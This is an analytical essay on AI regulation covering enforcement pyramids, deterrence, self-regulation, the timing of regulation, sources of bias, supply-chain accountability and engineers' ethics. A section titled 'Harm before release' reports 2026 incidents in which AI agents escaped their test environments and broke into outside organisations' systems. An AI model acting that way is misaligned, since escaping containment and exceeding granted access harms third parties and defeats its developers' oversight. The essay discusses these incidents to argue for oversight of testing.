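Rejected job applicants are a difficult case because they don't know one another and often don't know that software rejected them. Full access to information is also harder to justify for some AI systems than for a nursing home. An outside group that held the details of a dangerous model could leak them, so a legislature might limit access to a few vetted experts and accept that this makes the group easier to capture.

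### What better detection does to a firm's incentives

An example with invented numbers shows how insiders and outside groups might change a firm's behaviour. Making the hiring tool lawful would cost the vendor 4 million, and the fine for a breach is 15 million. If the regulator detects only 5 per cent of breaches, the expected fine is 0.05 × 15 million, or 0.75 million, so a vendor that cares only about money will evade the law.

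With a fine of 15 million and a compliance cost of 4 million, complying becomes cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds about 27 per cent. The regulator's own inspectors may never reach that level. But detection might rise to 30 per cent if engineers report what they know, which depends partly on whistleblower protection, and an applicants' group tests the tool from outside. The expected fine would then be 4.5 million, and the vendor would save half a million by complying.

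The legislature could leave detection at 5 per cent and raise the fine instead, but the fine would have to exceed 80 million, and a court might refuse to impose that on a small vendor. Braithwaite suggests another way to improve detection: let an insider prosecute the company and keep 25 per cent of the penalty. With a fine of 15 million, the insider would receive 3.75 million.

The calculation assumes that the vendor knows the odds, cares only about average costs and always pays the full fine after detection. It also assumes that the regulator never fines a firm that complied. Small departures from these assumptions can reverse the result:

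- If only half of detected breaches lead to a fine, the expected fine at 30 per cent detection falls to 2.25 million and evasion pays again. Detection would have to exceed 53 per cent.
- If the vendor has only 10 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, the expected loss is 3 million, and evasion also pays.
- If the regulator wrongly fines 5 per cent of compliant firms, complying costs 4.75 million on average, which is more than the 4.5 million expected from evading.
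- If a fine also drives away customers worth 5 million, the break-even chance of detection drops to 20 per cent.

Detection may also fall once managers learn that staff are talking to the regulator, because managers can keep test results out of writing or restrict who sees them. Stricter standards can also reduce compliance. If a new rule raises the cost of compliance to 5 million, the vendor in this example goes back to evasion. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser derived a general version of this result, in which firms that comply perform better as a standard becomes stricter, but fewer firms comply, and past some point the overall outcome gets worse.

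### Which instruments work together

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid mainly describes how the state escalates its responses. *Smart Regulation*, a 1998 book on environmental policy by Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair, extended the pyramid to three sides, one each for government, for business regulating itself, and for third parties such as campaigners, banks and customers. A response can start on one side and continue on another. For example, an industry body might warn the hiring vendor and expel it, and a government agency might then prosecute.

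In some cases one side can be enough on its own. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Regulatory Theory*, point to the Forest Stewardship Council, whose strongest sanction is a consumer boycott of uncertified timber. This approach would be hard to copy for hiring software, because the employer chooses the product but the applicant bears the harm.

Gunningham and Sinclair prefer a mix of instruments to a single one, but they warn against using every instrument that looks compatible. They recommend using the fewest that will achieve the result, starting with the less intrusive ones.

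Instruments tend to support each other when one makes up for another's weakness. Published test results can help an applicant prove a case in court, and the risk of losing that case gives the vendor a reason to test properly. A large employer can also use its contracts to set standards for small developers that no inspector would visit.

In other combinations, the instruments interfere with each other. A tax on harm lets each firm find the cheapest way to reduce it, but a rule that also dictates the technique takes that choice away. If the law required one particular bias test alongside a general duty to look for problems, many vendors might run the test and look no further. Heavy fines can ruin a voluntary fault-reporting scheme, because a firm that reports a fault supplies evidence against itself. Agencies can also undermine one another, and Lee and colleagues worry about regulators with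 uncoordinated pyramids.

Persuasion and punishment can conflict. A review of more than 50 psychological studies, which Ayres and Braithwaite cite, found that rewards, surveillance and deadlines often reduced people's later motivation to do a task for its own sake. Such experiments mostly involve children and students, so they are only suggestive about companies. To avoid this conflict, Ayres and Braithwaite propose that regulators keep severe sanctions in the background, so that everyone knows about them but inspectors seldom mention them.

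### Making firms write their own rules

Detailed government rules fit some firms badly, and voluntary codes allow managers to ignore inconvenient advice. Enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite first proposed in 1982, is meant to avoid both problems. Each firm writes rules for its own circumstances. After public-interest groups have had a chance to comment, a public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The firm then pays for its own independent inspection team, and government inspectors check whether that team is tough enough.

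Two features distinguish this from an ordinary company code. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the firm wrote them, and the head of the inspection team faces criminal liability for failing to tell the agency whenever managers overrule the team's directives. At the hiring vendor, the rules might require engineers to compare scores for applicants with and without career breaks before every update. If a sales director overruled the inspection team and released an update that failed this check, the head of the team would have to report it to the agency.

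Small firms may lack the staff for such a system. Ayres and Braithwaite would have regulators inspect these firms directly, or let the firms follow a standard set of rules unless they proposed their own.

Management-based regulation, associated with the scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, is closely related to enforced self-regulation. The law requires a firm to identify the risks its business creates, plan how to control them and carry out the plan. In food safety, for instance, a meat processor has to work out where contamination could enter its production line and monitor those points. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, treat management-based and enforced self-regulation as the same thing. The two overlap a good deal, but a management-based law doesn't always require a public agency to approve the plan.

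Clark and Hadfield contrast this approach with command and control and with performance-based regulation, in which the regulator specifies a result and the firm chooses how to achieve it. Performance rules are attractive when the regulator can measure the result. The regulator might set a maximum gap between men's and women's scores, but it would struggle to set a numerical standard for "does not help anyone commit a serious crime". A management-based rule can still apply there, because it requires the firm to investigate the risk and show how it did so.

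In Competition Policy International's *Machine Learning* (2023), Coglianese also argues for flexibility on the grounds that machine-learning systems differ enormously in type and use, and even the same algorithm can perform differently as it receives new data. A uniform technical rule that suits software for reading X-rays may be irrelevant to a hiring tool or out of date within a year. Coglianese concludes that several specialised agencies should regulate AI, using flexible methods such as management-based regulation and developing their own expertise in data science. In the same collection, Marco Almada argues that rules specifying what designers must build into software work only for well-defined problems that programmers can express clearly in code.

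The argument from variety is convincing against uniform, detailed technical standards, but it doesn't rule out other uniform duties. A legislature could require every developer to report serious accidents or keep test records, whatever its system does. Flexible rules also require considerable expertise from the regulator. An official who can't judge the quality of a bias test can't judge a vendor's plan for testing bias either, and may approve a weak plan because it is long and well written.

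### The record in other industries

The clearest figures in favour of self-regulation are inspection rates. The National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body operating under American securities law, inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968. In 1969 the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. These figures cover different firms in different years, and they measure inspections rather than frauds prevented.

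Company inspectors may also be more thorough than government inspectors. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company that Braithwaite studied, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. At another company, a quality manager who suspected that laboratory staff were ignoring bad results slipped understrength samples into the tests to see who noticed. An AI developer could similarly give its evaluators a model with a known fault. Employees don't always welcome such attention, and a production manager in Guatemala complained about the auditors from headquarters.

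These companies chose to inspect themselves well, and Ayres and Braithwaite describe the drug firms with such teams as among the more reputable. They admit that firms able to regulate themselves are not necessarily willing to. Clark and Hadfield cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as a warning about relying on mixtures of public and private regulation, but they find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices.

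Evidence about the pyramid is mixed in quality. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite, who is assessing his own theory, lists publications that he says show the pyramid is effective. They include a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime, a study of companies' compliance with disclosure rules, and more than 100 working papers from an Australian centre for research on tax. Many of the tax papers rely on qualitative evaluations, which can explain why taxpayers cooperated but are worse at showing how many would have paid anyway.

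Research on regulation has a gap in how regulators detect breaches, which is where AI regulators most need help because they may not know which sites to visit. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what the main theories offer a regulator that has trouble finding breaches. They note that extensive studies describe how inspectors negotiate and choose sanctions once they are on site.

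### Does the pyramid fit AI?

Tit for tat depends on repeated encounters, which AI regulators will have with only some firms. A handful of large developers release new models regularly and expect to deal with the same officials for years. They resemble the concentrated industries in which Australian regulators were most cooperative, so persuasion may work with them, but capture is a serious danger. Thousands of smaller companies may sell one product and disappear. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails in one-off encounters with firms that care only about profit. They add that punishing everyone would cost too much, so the regulator has to reserve punishment for the most serious offences.

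Breaches are hard to detect in both groups. Nursing home inspectors could see a resident tied to a chair, but bias in a hiring tool may show up only in a comparison of thousands of scores, which the vendor holds. Tit for tat does little here, because a regulator that can't tell cooperation from evasion will reward both. Tripartism and tips from insiders would help, as in the detection example, but only with faults that someone has noticed.

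Sometimes the developer doesn't know how to comply either. If engineers have no reliable method of preventing a model from giving dangerous advice, neither persuasion nor a fine will produce one. Under the pyramid, the regulator would then move to the top level and stop the firm from offering the product.

The most serious objection to the pyramid is that some harm can't be undone. A pyramid lets the regulator try one measure, then a stronger one if the first fails. This is reasonable when a failed attempt does little harm, as when a vendor makes poor use of its month's grace and some more applicants receive unfair scores. It is a mistake when the first failure could be a catastrophe, or when a developer has published a dangerous model that anyone can copy. By the time the regulator learns that persuasion has failed, the later steps can punish the developer but can't reverse the harm.

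Braithwaite's answer is fairly weak. He keeps the presumption in favour of dialogue even for an operator that flouts its duty to run a nuclear power plant safely, and lets regulators override it only for "compelling reasons". But a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts, so the dialogue takes place after the state has already used one of its strongest powers. Many AI developers, by contrast, can release a product without anyone's approval.

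A better reply from defenders of the theory is that grave risks justify starting higher up the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes energy-efficiency regulators who used an "inversed" pyramid, becoming more flexible and cooperative once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite's own "benign big guns" include agencies that can keep a new drug or car off the market. An AI regulator could likewise require approval before the release of the most dangerous systems and relax its demands on developers with a good record.

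This reply answers the objection but gives up part of the original theory. Braithwaite describes the pyramid as a dynamic model that does not specify in advance which matters belong at which level, but starting higher up requires deciding this in advance. The energy case is also a weak test, since a badly insulated building can usually be fixed later. With AI, someone would have to decide before release which systems are too dangerous for persuasion, often using tests the developer designed.

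## Which stage of development to regulate

Anyone who decides before release whether an AI system is too dangerous must do so before most of its effects have appeared. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

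A welfare office that is considering buying fraud-detection software can drop the idea at a single meeting. Five years later, it may have dismissed the staff who checked claims by hand and rewritten its procedures around the software's scores. By then it knows which claimants the software treats unfairly, but it can't easily stop using it.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily reverse. AI developers release new versions often, which gives engineers and regulators repeated chances to intervene early, with some experience of the previous version. This helps with faults that carry over between versions, such as bias, but much less with abilities that first appear in a new version.

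### Radio, the telephone and types of risk

Black and Murray looked at when governments regulated earlier technologies and found two common paths. On both, inventors prove an idea, build a prototype and develop a commercial product. The product then either needs a licence or approval before it goes on sale, or goes straight to market, with governments responding to problems afterwards.

Radio needed early approval. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated it in 1896, governments held an international conference on it in Berlin in 1906, and in 1910 the US Congress noted that limited space on the airwaves made regulation necessary. The telephone, by contrast, went straight to market, and American law did not regulate that market until 1910, 34 years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the device. By then Americans were making 391 calls a day for every 1,000 people, up from 37 in 1895. Black and Murray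 regard the 1910 law as a discredited attempt to create natural monopolies and blame it for AT&T's monopoly.

The timing differed because radio stations had to share a limited range of frequencies, while a telephone company could add wires if someone paid for them. Danger had little to do with it then, but since the deregulation of the 1980s, governments have tended to require advance approval only for safety or security, as with medicines and medical devices. Self-driving cars seem to be following this model. Black and Murray wrote in 2019 that no state allowed unregulated testing of them on public roads.

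These cases don't show that early regulation escapes the dilemma. Legislators could act early on radio because they already understood the shortage of frequencies. Britain had a law on powered road vehicles in 1861, some two decades before the first modern cars, because people already knew what could go wrong on a shared road. The early rules dealt with harms that people could foresee, such as those from speed and weight, but ignored noise.

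Black and Murray also match the timing of regulation to the type of risk. They ask whether the harm falls on individuals or spreads through a whole system, and whether compensation could make up for it.

| | Compensation can make up for the harm | Compensation cannot make up for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on individuals | Liability after the event, as with faulty products, or authorisation in advance where more caution seems wise, as in financial services | A licence before sale, continued monitoring and stricter rules on consent, as with medicines |
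| Harm spreads through a system | Rules before use as well as remedies afterwards, as with payment systems | Tight control of development as well as use, as with nuclear power and genetically modified organisms |

Consent explains part of the difference between the rows. A patient can accept a medicine's risks for herself, but a bank customer cannot accept the risk of a payment system failing on behalf of everyone else who relies on it.

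AI models are hard to place in this table. A general-purpose model might help one customer write advertisements and another assess patients, and its developer may release it before knowing about either use. A risk can also change type as a product spreads. Someone rejected by one bank's faulty loan-scoring model can try another bank, but can't borrow anywhere if nearly every bank uses the same model. Black and Murray think governments misjudged the internet by treating its risks as individual when they were systemic. The table helps a regulator who already knows what type of risk a system poses, but early in development often nobody knows this.

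### Where harm enters the life-cycle

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She improves the model by adding records of more women who had heart attacks. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates applicants for laboratory jobs, after finding that it marks women down. It doesn't help, because the model learns from people's ratings of past applicants, and adding more of these ratings repeats the same prejudice.

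The two models had similar problems, but the faults arose in different ways and needed different repairs. Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm, which they call biases, and link each to a part of the life-cycle.

Measurement bias comes from the choice of what to measure, which is part of design as much as data collection. American courts have used software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Such software often measures crime by arrests, because nobody can count crimes directly. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so arrest records are a less reliable guide to crime there. One widely used product wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants.

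Data collection can also leave people out, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. About 45 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, and only 1 per cent came from China. Software trained on it was worse, for instance, at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a perfect sample can cause trouble if the world it describes is unfair, a problem known as historical bias. Models that learned the meanings of words from large collections of text associated "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.

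Aggregation bias can arise in training when engineers use a single model for groups whose data mean different things. Researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that might have looked aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, which general-purpose language software would miss. Learning bias comes from the engineers' technical goals. For example, shrinking a model tends to preserve its performance on common cases but worsen it on rare ones.

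Evaluation can hide all these faults. In two common collections of test photographs for face-analysis software, only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images showed dark-skinned women, so commercial products could score well overall while performing drastically worse on those women. After release, people may use a model for a job it wasn't built for, which is called deployment bias. For example, courts have used scores that predict future crime to help decide the length of sentences. The classification has no category for retirement, but keeping a model too long would produce representation bias, since data that described Boston well 30 years ago won't describe it well now.

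This supports the premise that harms arise at different stages, although most of these faults hurt people only after release. Evaluation bias corrupts the checks made before a product goes on sale, and deployment bias arises only after them, which weakens the argument that it doesn't matter where a fault enters as long as somebody catches it before sale. A test before release may also show that a model fails women without showing why, and the engineers would then have to go back to the data or the labels to repair it.

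Suresh and Guttag don't estimate how much harm each source causes, so a regulator can't use their classification to decide where to spend most of its budget. The classification also concerns faults in models, so it leaves out the treatment of data workers and the misuse of a model that works as its makers intended.

### How organisations oversee systems in use

Deployment bias is the responsibility of whoever runs the system day to day. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in active use. In each 45-minute interview (approximately), the researchers and the practitioner together drew a diagram of how the system worked and where people could step in.

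In four of the systems, the AI's output was final. Four others could act alone under certain conditions. For example, an insurance company lets its software deny a simple claim if the software's confidence is above a threshold the company chose. All other claims go to an analyst. A customer can appeal, but only after the denial. In five systems, a person had to approve the output, and in the remaining seven, people used it as one part of a larger task.

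All four systems whose output was final were subject to legal regulation, which suggests that the law reaches some of the places where human control is weakest. But the law didn't always ensure that a person checked the most important step. One system films people over 65 doing exercises, turns the video into a skeletal animation, and uses a second model to produce a report on their physical risks. A physiotherapist checks the quality of the animation, but nobody checks the report before the user gets it.

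Most of the practitioners couldn't point to any guidelines on good AI governance, though they could point to laws or to standards in their own field. This weakens the case for relying heavily on voluntary guidance. Where no stricter rule applied, practice depended on individual choices. The developer of a tool that gives students feedback on quizzes decided which safety checks it should pass and how strict they should be. An organisation that had bought a writing assistant chose the least restrictive filter available.

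Jorgensen and colleagues report that organisations do much of their thinking about governance between building a system and putting it to use, and recommend starting before development and revisiting it throughout the life-cycle. Some practitioners said they had no AI-specific governance when they built their systems and were adding it later, when changes usually cost more.

The study also gives a reason to qualify the premise that people at each stage know most about what is going wrong there. Some practitioners realised only midway through the interview that their system contained more than one model. They may still have known more than any outsider, but an inspector who relied on their first description would have missed a model.

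The sample of twenty systems is small, and the researchers recruited largely through their own contacts, so careless organisations are probably under-represented. The study also cannot show which kinds of oversight work. For example, a person who must approve every output may come to trust the software too much and approve its mistakes (automation bias).

### Many hands in the supply chain

Many of the organisations in the Fabric study had bought their AI systems from other companies, which gave them less control over how the systems worked inside and could make faults hard to trace and correct. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that this is now normal for AI. The problem of many hands used to concern people within one organisation, or a vendor who combined parts into a finished product. Now several companies may each keep control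 of a component and supply it as a service while the product is running.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The maker of a model doesn't know everything its customers will use the model for, and the customers don't know how the maker trained and tested it. In many cases, therefore, nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk reliably.

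*Position is Power* (2025) gives an example from chatbots. Each company in a chatbot's supply chain can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message, but can see only what it added. A provider might tell the model to keep its answers short, while a pharmacy tells it to list side effects. If the model then leaves out a side effect, neither company has the full set of instructions that would explain why.

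Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for governing such chains. This seems too strong, because a partial assessment can still find serious faults, and the law can require companies to share what they know. They suggest some ways to do this, such as requiring providers to ask customers how they intend to use a model, though they warn that this reveals only another step or two of the chain. Their argument is more persuasive against a law that only requires each company to assess its own component.

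*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) traces engineers' habit of so often leaving responsibility to somebody else partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing the details of the others. In the paper's interviews, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised, one interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for bias. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he saw as a fact rather than making excuses.

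Interviewees believed they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients said that his firm screened its customers, which the developer of a general-purpose tool could hardly do. But he was also glad that programme managers dealt with users so that he didn't have to. People who work close to a system's use have a chance to learn about its harms, but their employer can organise the work so that they never do.

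The engineers may also be wrong to see the parts as separate. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues say in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack modularity. For example, if a facial recognition service performs badly on one group, every application that relies on it has the same fault.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This would be fairer than blaming only the last company in the chain, but it would give companies a reason to stay ignorant unless the law also held them responsible for what they should have known.

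Power in these chains is very unequal. Cobbe and colleagues describe a market consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, where smaller customers must accept standard contracts in which providers disclaim liability. They also criticised the draft EU AI Act because a customer who used a model for a purpose its maker hadn't intended could have become responsible for how the maker trained and tested it. The adopted Act also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

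In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. They began their search with 36 large model providers and could not see private deals, so the map is incomplete and densest around those providers. They describe resources and control as concentrated at the top of the chain, and use and risk as spreading rapidly at the bottom. A regulator could therefore influence thousands of products through rules for a few suppliers, even though it could never inspect every company.

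The law could also relieve victims of the need to find out who was at fault. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The company that deployed the system could pay the victim and then recover the money from its suppliers. This is a good way to compensate victims, but a small deployer may be unable to negotiate a contract that lets it recover anything from a very large supplier.

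### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused harm while their developers were still testing them. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

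These incidents are better evidence for the first premise than any classification of biases. Requiring approval at release would have been too late, because the harm occurred during evaluation, which is supposed to show whether release is safe. The outside organisations had not chosen to take part in the tests. The incidents also fit the second premise, because the developers designed and ran the tests and so were in the best position to prevent the harm.

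Two incidents are too few to show how common such incidents are, and both involved unusually capable systems. A half-finished model for scoring loan applications can't break into another company's computers. The incidents justify attention to the testing of AI agents that can act on outside systems, but not treating all AI development as hazardous.

### Does the EU AI Act cover testing?

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Some argue that the research exemption covers this kind of testing. Their reading is understandable, because legislators wanted developers to look for faults before selling a product.

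The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A break-in at another company is a real-world event, but a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment doesn't fit that definition well, so the companies seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

The Commission may have a stronger case under the Act's duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The reference to development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that the duties apply only to models already on the market. The outcome may then depend on which models were running and whether customers could already use them.

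The timing may also matter, because the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, after OpenAI's tests in July. Under either argument about the Act, it would still be illegal for a developer to break into other people's computers, since other laws apply to research.

So far the AI Office has moved up the enforcement pyramid one step at a time. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, then sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

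Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month, although the decision might slip into January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies on 6 December. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

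An exemption for all testing is hard to defend as policy, however the Act is interpreted. Exempting a test makes sense when a failure would affect only the researchers and their own equipment. But outsiders who could be harmed by a test have the same interest in protection whether or not the product is on sale.

### The burden on harmless research

The usual objection to regulating early in the life-cycle is that most research never harms anyone. Researchers abandon most of the ideas they try, so early rules apply mainly to work that the public will never encounter.

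In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 projects a year lead to a product, and each official approval costs €20,000. Requiring approval at the start of every project would cost €20 million, while requiring it only at release would cost €1 million. The extra €19 million would be spent on approving projects that never lead to a product. Early approval may also catch fewer problems, because examiners would have only a plan to look at. It might also deter a university group without a legal department from starting a project.

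The objection succeeds against requiring a licence for all AI research, but is much weaker against rules that apply only when an experiment could affect outsiders. A car maker can test a self-driving car on its own private track, but needs permission to use a public road. If ten of the 1,000 projects involve agents capable of damaging other people's systems, strict containment and independent checks at €200,000 per project would cost €2 million in total, and the other 990 projects would pay nothing.

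This solution assumes that somebody can identify the ten projects. Engineers sometimes learn what a model can do only by running the test that should have been contained, which is the Collingridge dilemma within a single laboratory. A cautious rule would require containment for the first tests of any model likely to be much more capable than its predecessors, and relax the requirement once the results are known. Some harmless models would then undergo expensive first tests. The expense is easier to justify when a mistake would harm outsiders, and developers can limit it by sharing facilities and methods.

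Research can also harm people without producing anything dangerous, as when the Swedish school tested facial recognition on pupils who weren't free to refuse. Rules on consent and personal data have to apply from the day researchers start collecting data. Researchers should also start recording then where the data came from and who labelled it, because these details are easy to record at the time and often impossible to reconstruct later. A university group that trains a small model on public weather data would have to do little more than keep those records, while a company testing agents that can attack computers would have to show, before the first run, how it will contain them.

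## Practitioners: what individuals can and cannot do

Engineers have to keep data records and contain an agent before its first run, and they also have to do much of what any AI law requires. If a statute says that hiring software must be fair, someone at the vendor has to choose which groups of applicants to compare and how big a gap between them is acceptable. Engineers are also often the first to notice a fault.

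Regulators therefore need practitioners to carry out rules and report problems. Whether the law should also impose duties on practitioners depends on how much they can do about the problems they notice.

### How practitioners divide responsibility

Orr and Davis asked 21 interviewees in Australia how they approached a project and where ethics came into it. Their work included government chatbots, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software for monitoring financial brokers. All 21 thought ethics was a critical part of the job.

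Practitioners said that they turn other people's instructions into software, and that what happens then depends on users and the software itself. They accepted some responsibility for their own part and assigned the rest to others.

Many practitioners trusted their employer's values without knowing them in detail. One called the company "highly, highly ethical" but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. Another, more critical, said that data scientists are told to maximise profit or clicks and get no moral guidance. A company's advertisements may then end up on a neo-Nazi website because that site's visitors click on them so reliably.

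Some expected the market to punish bad companies because users would abandon unethical products. This is optimistic for products such as hiring software, where the customer isn't the person harmed.

Interviewees also treated the software as partly responsible, because it keeps learning and does things nobody planned. One imagined explaining a patient's death by saying that the engineers had done a proper safety analysis but the system was so complicated that they missed something. That might be a fair defence for one engineer, but if everyone involved can use it, nobody answers for the death. Orr and Davis themselves assume that responsibility for a technology always leads back to people.

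One interviewee worried that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively", relying on their own experience without understanding what the choice means for others. Another described having only an afternoon to improve something that could have taken a week.

Orr and Davis conclude that no single party can look after the ethics of AI, and that the parties as a group need guidance and oversight at every stage, from conception to use. The interviews partly support this, because checking only one stage will miss a lot if people at each stage can pass responsibility to somebody else. But interviews can't show that oversight at every stage would reduce harm, and the overseers might pass on responsibility too. The sample was about three-quarters male and 85 per cent white, and the interviews took place before generative AI became widespread.

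### What helps and what gets in the way

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers far more people, drawing on 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies show practice improving. In the early ones, developers discovered bias "by happenstance" or raised it in "water cooler conversations", and some companies told staff to react to public scandals instead of looking for problems. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist staff, routine fairness tests and written records. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

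More than 120 of the papers nevertheless report that practitioners lack the expertise for this work, even when it is their job. In one study, participants mistakenly tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, as the imaginary legislature did with hiring software. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

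More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Practitioners get too little time and too few colleagues for it, and managers resist tests that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups struggle most because they are trying to survive and seldom have a dedicated team. Over 100 papers describe guidance and tools as too general, and many of the tools check a model's output but offer little help with labelling data or defining the problem.

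Learning from mentors and colleagues on the job helps practitioners, and tools work better when researchers design them with the people who will use them. When customers ask for explanations, a team can get the time to provide them. The law also helps, partly because staff can use the risk of a breach to get money and time from managers. In four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, privacy always came first, which fits the strength of existing privacy law. Companies often start hiring and writing policies in anticipation of regulation.

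Deng and colleagues argue that lawmakers should base rules on the decisions practitioners actually make. For hiring software, a rule could require the vendor to record why it chose past promotions as its measure of a good applicant, and to name the person who decides before each release whether the remaining gap is acceptable. That person would have to give reasons and show what the team did about the risks it found. Deng and colleagues also want the law to make companies develop trained staff and set up clear routes for raising concerns, because otherwise a firm may produce the paperwork without changing anything.

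This is sensible advice, but the studies don't test it. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what practitioners say about their work. People generally prefer rules that fit their current practices, but those practices are sometimes the problem. Five of the nine authors are at Microsoft Research, and such rules would bind Microsoft. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the findings may not hold.

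Engineers are also imperfect stand-ins for the public. In one survey in the review, a representative sample of Americans cared more about safety and privacy than AI practitioners did, while practitioners were more inclined to put fairness first. Giving engineers more discretion would shift decisions towards their own priorities.

### Four barriers

Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* groups the obstacles practitioners face into four. The first is perceived neutrality, the belief that a tool is neither good nor bad and that only its user is responsible. The second is a lack of power to act, and the third is the problem of many hands. The fourth is organisational culture, for example when developers at a start-up put off ethical concerns because they are only building a prototype, even though prototypes influence the finished product.

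An engineer can overcome the first barrier alone. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener announced that he didn't expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Wiener was famous enough to refuse without much risk to his career. Overcoming the other barriers depends mostly on how employers organise work and whom they listen to.

On the second barrier, Ruster cites research by David Gray Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist. The engineers also knew of several ways to respond, such as making a business case, refusing the task openly or quietly, or bargaining collectively. But many did nothing because they couldn't afford to lose the job, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or needed the job to keep a visa. Strict hierarchies made it hard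 to object, but some engineers found it just as hard in a friendly workplace.

Ruster then compares the barriers with the usual remedies, technical toolkits that adjust algorithms and working processes. The barriers also lie in incentives, company rules and beliefs about what the technology is for. A better bias test won't help an engineer whose manager has already decided to ignore the result, though it may still be worth having because a documented result is harder to ignore than a hunch.

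### Codes of ethics

The simplest way to try to influence individuals is to give them a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, has a code under which members should avoid harm and be honest. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether this code changes decisions. They gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. Those participants' answers did not observably differ from a control group's.

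The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code has little immediate effect. It is weaker evidence about codes that people study for years or that a professional body enforces, because participants answered hypothetical questions and risked nothing by ignoring the code. A code may also give an engineer who already objects to something a text to quote to a manager.

Company codes have a similar record. Ruster describes a 1990s study of ethics programmes among the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue. Most had adopted codes and policies, which cost little, but the companies varied greatly in how far they put them into practice. The researchers concluded that the programmes depend heavily on support from the rest of the organisation. A law requiring every AI developer to adopt a code would probably produce many codes without ensuring that developers put them into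 practice.

### Would a licence help?

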